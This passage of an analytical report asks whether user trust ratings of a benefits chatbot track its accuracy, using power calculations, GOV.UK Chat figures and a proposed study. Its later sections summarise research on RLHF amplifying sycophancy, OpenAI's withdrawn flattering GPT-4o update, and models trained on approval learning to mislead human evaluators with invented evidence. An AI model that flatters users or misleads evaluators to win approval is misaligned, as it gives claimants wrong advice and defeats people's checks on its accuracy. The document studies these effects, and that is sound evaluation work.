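The standard deviation of these ratings is about 0.92. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of ratings needed for each version is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 / 0.0148)²,

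or about 60,000. For a question about trust, with its smaller *d* of 0.084, the number is about 220,000. Experts would have the same chance of detecting the improvement if they marked about 200 randomly chosen answers from each version.

The straight-line formula assumes that users judge each answer without learning whether it was right. Some claimants find out, and in Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning the truth raised *d* for trust to 1.935. The next table assumes that a given share of users learn the truth before they rate, that this is equally likely for right and wrong answers, and that these users react as strongly as the experiment's participants did.

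| Share of users who learn the truth | Trust ratings needed per version to detect a rise from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 220,000 |
| 10% | 23,000 |
| 25% | 5,900 |
| 50% | 1,900 |
| All | 620 |

A builder would therefore gain more from helping users find out whether answers were right than from collecting more ratings. If half of all users found out, 1,900 ratings would be a realistic target for a busy chatbot. The assumption that people find out about right and wrong answers equally often is doubtful, though, because a claimant wrongly told not to apply may never learn of the mistake.

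### Why more raters do not remove a bias

A larger sample reduces random error but not errors that affect every rating. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, expressed confidence changed accuracy ratings by about 0.15 points, as much as correctness did. If an update made a chatbot sound confident instead of unsure in 10% of its answers, the average rating would rise by about 0.015 points, the same as if accuracy had improved from 80% to 90%.

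Suppose the builder thinks there is an even chance that an update raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, and an even chance that accuracy stayed at 80%. The average rating then rises by exactly *δ* = 0.0148 points, the amount the improvement would predict. The likelihood ratio in favour of an improvement is

*e*^(*δ*² / 2*s*²), where *s*² = 2 × 0.92² / *n* + *τ*².

Here *n* is the number of ratings for each version, and *τ* is how much the average rating typically changes between versions for reasons other than accuracy, such as tone, speed or a different mix of questions.

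| Ratings per version | Chance that accuracy improved, if nothing else affects ratings | Chance that accuracy improved, if *τ* is 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| 60,000 | 98.0% | 51.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 51.1% |

With 60,000 ratings, the builder could be almost sure whether accuracy had changed, provided nothing else affected the ratings. But if other influences amounted to only 0.05 points, even an unlimited number of ratings would leave the builder almost as unsure as before, because the builder would know the average rating precisely but not why it had changed.

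The value of 0.05 for *τ* is an assumption, but it is only a third of the difference that expressed confidence made. A builder could estimate *τ* by releasing versions that give the same advice in different styles and measuring how much their scores vary. Giving two versions the same style would reduce *τ*.

### GOV.UK Chat's ratings and accuracy

User ratings can be compared with accuracy for GOV.UK Chat because the government has published figures for both. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that the team evaluated the system with expert assessors, tested it on a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people to try it. The ratings from late 2023 appear in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024), and the later figures come from the Government Digital Service post of March 2026.

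| Measure | Earlier figure | Figure published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who found it useful | Nearly 70% | 73% |
| Users who were satisfied | Just under 65% | 64% |
| Accuracy of answers | 76% | 90% |

Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points while the ratings hardly moved. The straight-line formula would predict this, since a 14-point gain in accuracy would add only about 0.02 points to an average rating out of five. But the figures are weak evidence for the formula because only 45 survey responses came from the app. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points for usefulness and 14 for satisfaction, so the survey could have missed a fall in usefulness to 60% or a rise to 86%.

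The two surveys also covered different people and products, with invited users trying a prototype in 2023 and later respondents using a chatbot inside an app. The team gives no date for the 76%, which it calls its "earliest benchmark", so that figure may not describe the version people rated in 2023.

Slower responses may also have hidden the effect of better answers. The team found that recent models were more powerful but slower, and an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. If users liked the better answers but disliked the longer wait, as the team's speed tests suggest, the two effects could have cancelled out, and a builder looking only at satisfaction would have seen no change.

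In 2023, nearly 70% of users found the chatbot useful, but its answers were not as accurate as the team wanted for GOV.UK. In its account of the system's development, the Government Digital Service describes those results as promising but says accuracy and safety needed work. A team that had relied on the ratings could have launched more than two years too early.

Neither survey question was about trust, so the comparison doesn't show how trust scores would have changed. The team could publish its trust results alongside accuracy for each version. The web pilot's 576 surveys would give a margin of error of about 4 points, still too wide to detect the small changes the formula predicts.

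### When ratings become the target

Developers also use ratings to change how a model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. Further training then makes responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. Traits that people rate highly become more common, whether or not they make the answers more accurate.

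Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in ratings can grow. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each response is proportional to

old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward),

where *β* is the strength of the training.

Suppose a claimant has £17,000 in savings and wrongly believes that she still qualifies for a benefit. Before training, the chatbot agrees with her 10% of the time and corrects her otherwise. If users' ratings lead the reward model to score every agreeing reply 0.5 points higher than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.5*β*). The chatbot would then agree with her 23% of the time at *β* = 2, 45% at *β* = 4 and 69% at *β* = 6. These differences come only from the strength of the training,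 since users' preferences are the same in all three cases.

Optimising for human preferences can make replies more or less sycophantic, depending on whether agreeing or correcting replies score higher. Shapira and colleagues added a user's false belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch increased sycophancy on these questions but reduced it on the others, so optimising for human preferences improved many answers.

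Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the reply, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer the reply that confirms it. They have not tested this. If they are right, ratings from a benefits chatbot's own users would be particularly risky to train on, and ratings from independent advisers would be safer.

A withdrawn update to ChatGPT shows how such ratings can mislead a company. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had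 limited sycophancy.

User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The company released the update based on the positive results and later called this "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking a release because of experts' concerns even when user tests look good.

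OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. It also gives no accuracy figures for the two versions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with mistakes that users eventually discover, but not with those they never notice.

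### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot. They trained models to answer questions about long stories or to write computer programs. People then judged a sample of the outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

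| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automated tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. After the models were trained on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the outputs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The trained models became better at inventing plausible evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

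However, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems with the experiment when they examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories at all. The trained model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

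The three researchers repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two kinds of training. They accept that optimising for users' feedback can encourage a model to mislead, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how much this happens in normal training.

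The story experiment had a flaw that resembles a real problem with trust scores. Its reward model scored arguments without the story, much as a claimant might rate an answer without opening the guidance. When the reward model was given the story, training improved accuracy. But missing information was not enough by itself to make accuracy fall as the reward rose. When the researchers cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not get worse. A builder that wants to train on ratings should at least make sure that raters have read the relevant page.

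A friendly tone can also tempt people to overestimate a model's accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, error rates on ordinary factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap between the warmer models and the originals was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. Models trained the same way to give cold, direct replies did not show this consistent decline in accuracy, so the training process alone probably did not cause it.

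By the straight-line formula, an extra 7.43 points of error would lower the average accuracy rating by only 0.011 points. If the friendlier tone raised ratings by more than that, users would rate the less accurate version higher. Standard tests might not reveal the problem either, because most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics.

### A study for the benefits chatbot

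A builder could measure how much its own trust scores indicate about accuracy by combining the methods of several earlier studies. It would first draw 200 questions at random from the chatbot's logs. Benefits advisers would write or approve a correct answer to each one, then make a second version with one error, such as a changed savings limit, a missing condition or an English deadline applied to a Scottish claimant. The tone, length and links would stay the same.

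The errors should resemble the chatbot's real ones, so the advisers would also mark a random sample of its answers to see what kinds of error occur and how often. An automated grader could mark more answers if the builder corrects for the grader's mistakes. The sample must not consist only of answers that users complained about or monitoring software flagged, because those are more likely to be wrong than a typical answer.

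People who had recently claimed benefits would each see eight of the questions, with the right or altered version chosen at random. They would answer on behalf of an invented claimant, so that nobody acted on false advice about their own money, and would earn a bonus for correct decisions. Half would give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, which would make it possible to calculate the two rates of appropriate reliance. The other half would see the chatbot's answer straight away, as real users do.

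| What the researchers record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Ratings of trust and likely accuracy before the truth | Whether users distinguish right answers from wrong ones unaided |
| Whether the person opens the linked page | Whether ratings are more informative when people check |
| The person's final decision | Whether trust predicts reliance on right and wrong advice |
| Ratings after the truth | Whether the scale registers accuracy once people know it |

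Participants would learn the correct answers only after finishing all eight questions, so that a correction could not affect their next rating. The researchers could also show half of the participants a friendlier version of each answer. The builder could then compare the effects of friendliness and accuracy on the ratings to find how large a difference in tone would change them as much as a ten-point change in accuracy.

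With 600 participants, the study would produce 4,800 ratings, or 12 for each version of each question. That is slightly fewer than the 5,151 people in Warren and colleagues' experiment, but the ratings would cover 200 questions instead of three. The number of questions matters because some errors are much easier to notice than others. If the true gap between right and wrong answers varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, an experiment with three questions has a margin of error of about ±0.34 on the average *d*, even with more than 5,000 people. With 200 questions, the margin would be about ±0.07.

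The builder should decide in advance what result would justify using the trust score as evidence of accuracy. Even if *d* were 0.5, roughly six times what Warren and colleagues found, detecting a rise from 80% to 90% accuracy would take about 6,300 ratings per version. If *d* were close to 0.08, the builder should stop using the score to judge accuracy.

The study would show how people rate individual answers. The builder would also need to record the trust score and accuracy of every release to learn whether the score follows accuracy across releases. With ten releases, the correlation between the score and accuracy would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant, so this check could take years.

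### What a trust score is still good for

Trust scores can help predict whether people will keep using a system. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour in a personal conflict. In the two experiments where the researchers compared AI replies directly, people who received endorsement reported 6% to 8% more trust in the model's abilities and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

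Trust and intended use rose together, although the replies were often bad advice. In two of the experiments, the replies that sided with the person contradicted a crowd's consensus that the person was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not actual visits, and personal conflicts differ from benefits questions. Still, a public body could reasonably use trust scores to help forecast how many claimants will turn to the chatbot when deciding how many helpline staff it needs.

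The scores are less useful for predicting whether those claimants will reach the right answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a one-unit increase in trust multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by about 1.09, but the 95% confidence interval (about 0.9 to 1.3) includes no effect.

Low ratings can still help a builder find problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though the problem may be a slow reply or a rude tone. People who complain may know something that people answering a routine survey do not. If experts checked a sample of the answers that drew complaints and an equal number of randomly chosen answers, the builder could see whether the first group contains more errors. A complaint that quotes a letter from the benefits office is worth reading first.

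Low trust in an accurate chatbot is also worth investigating. If experts find that 97% of its answers about child benefit are right but claimants rarely act on them, the builder could make the source pages easier to check or explain how advisers test the answers. The builder could then measure whether claimants follow more of the right advice without also following more of the wrong advice.
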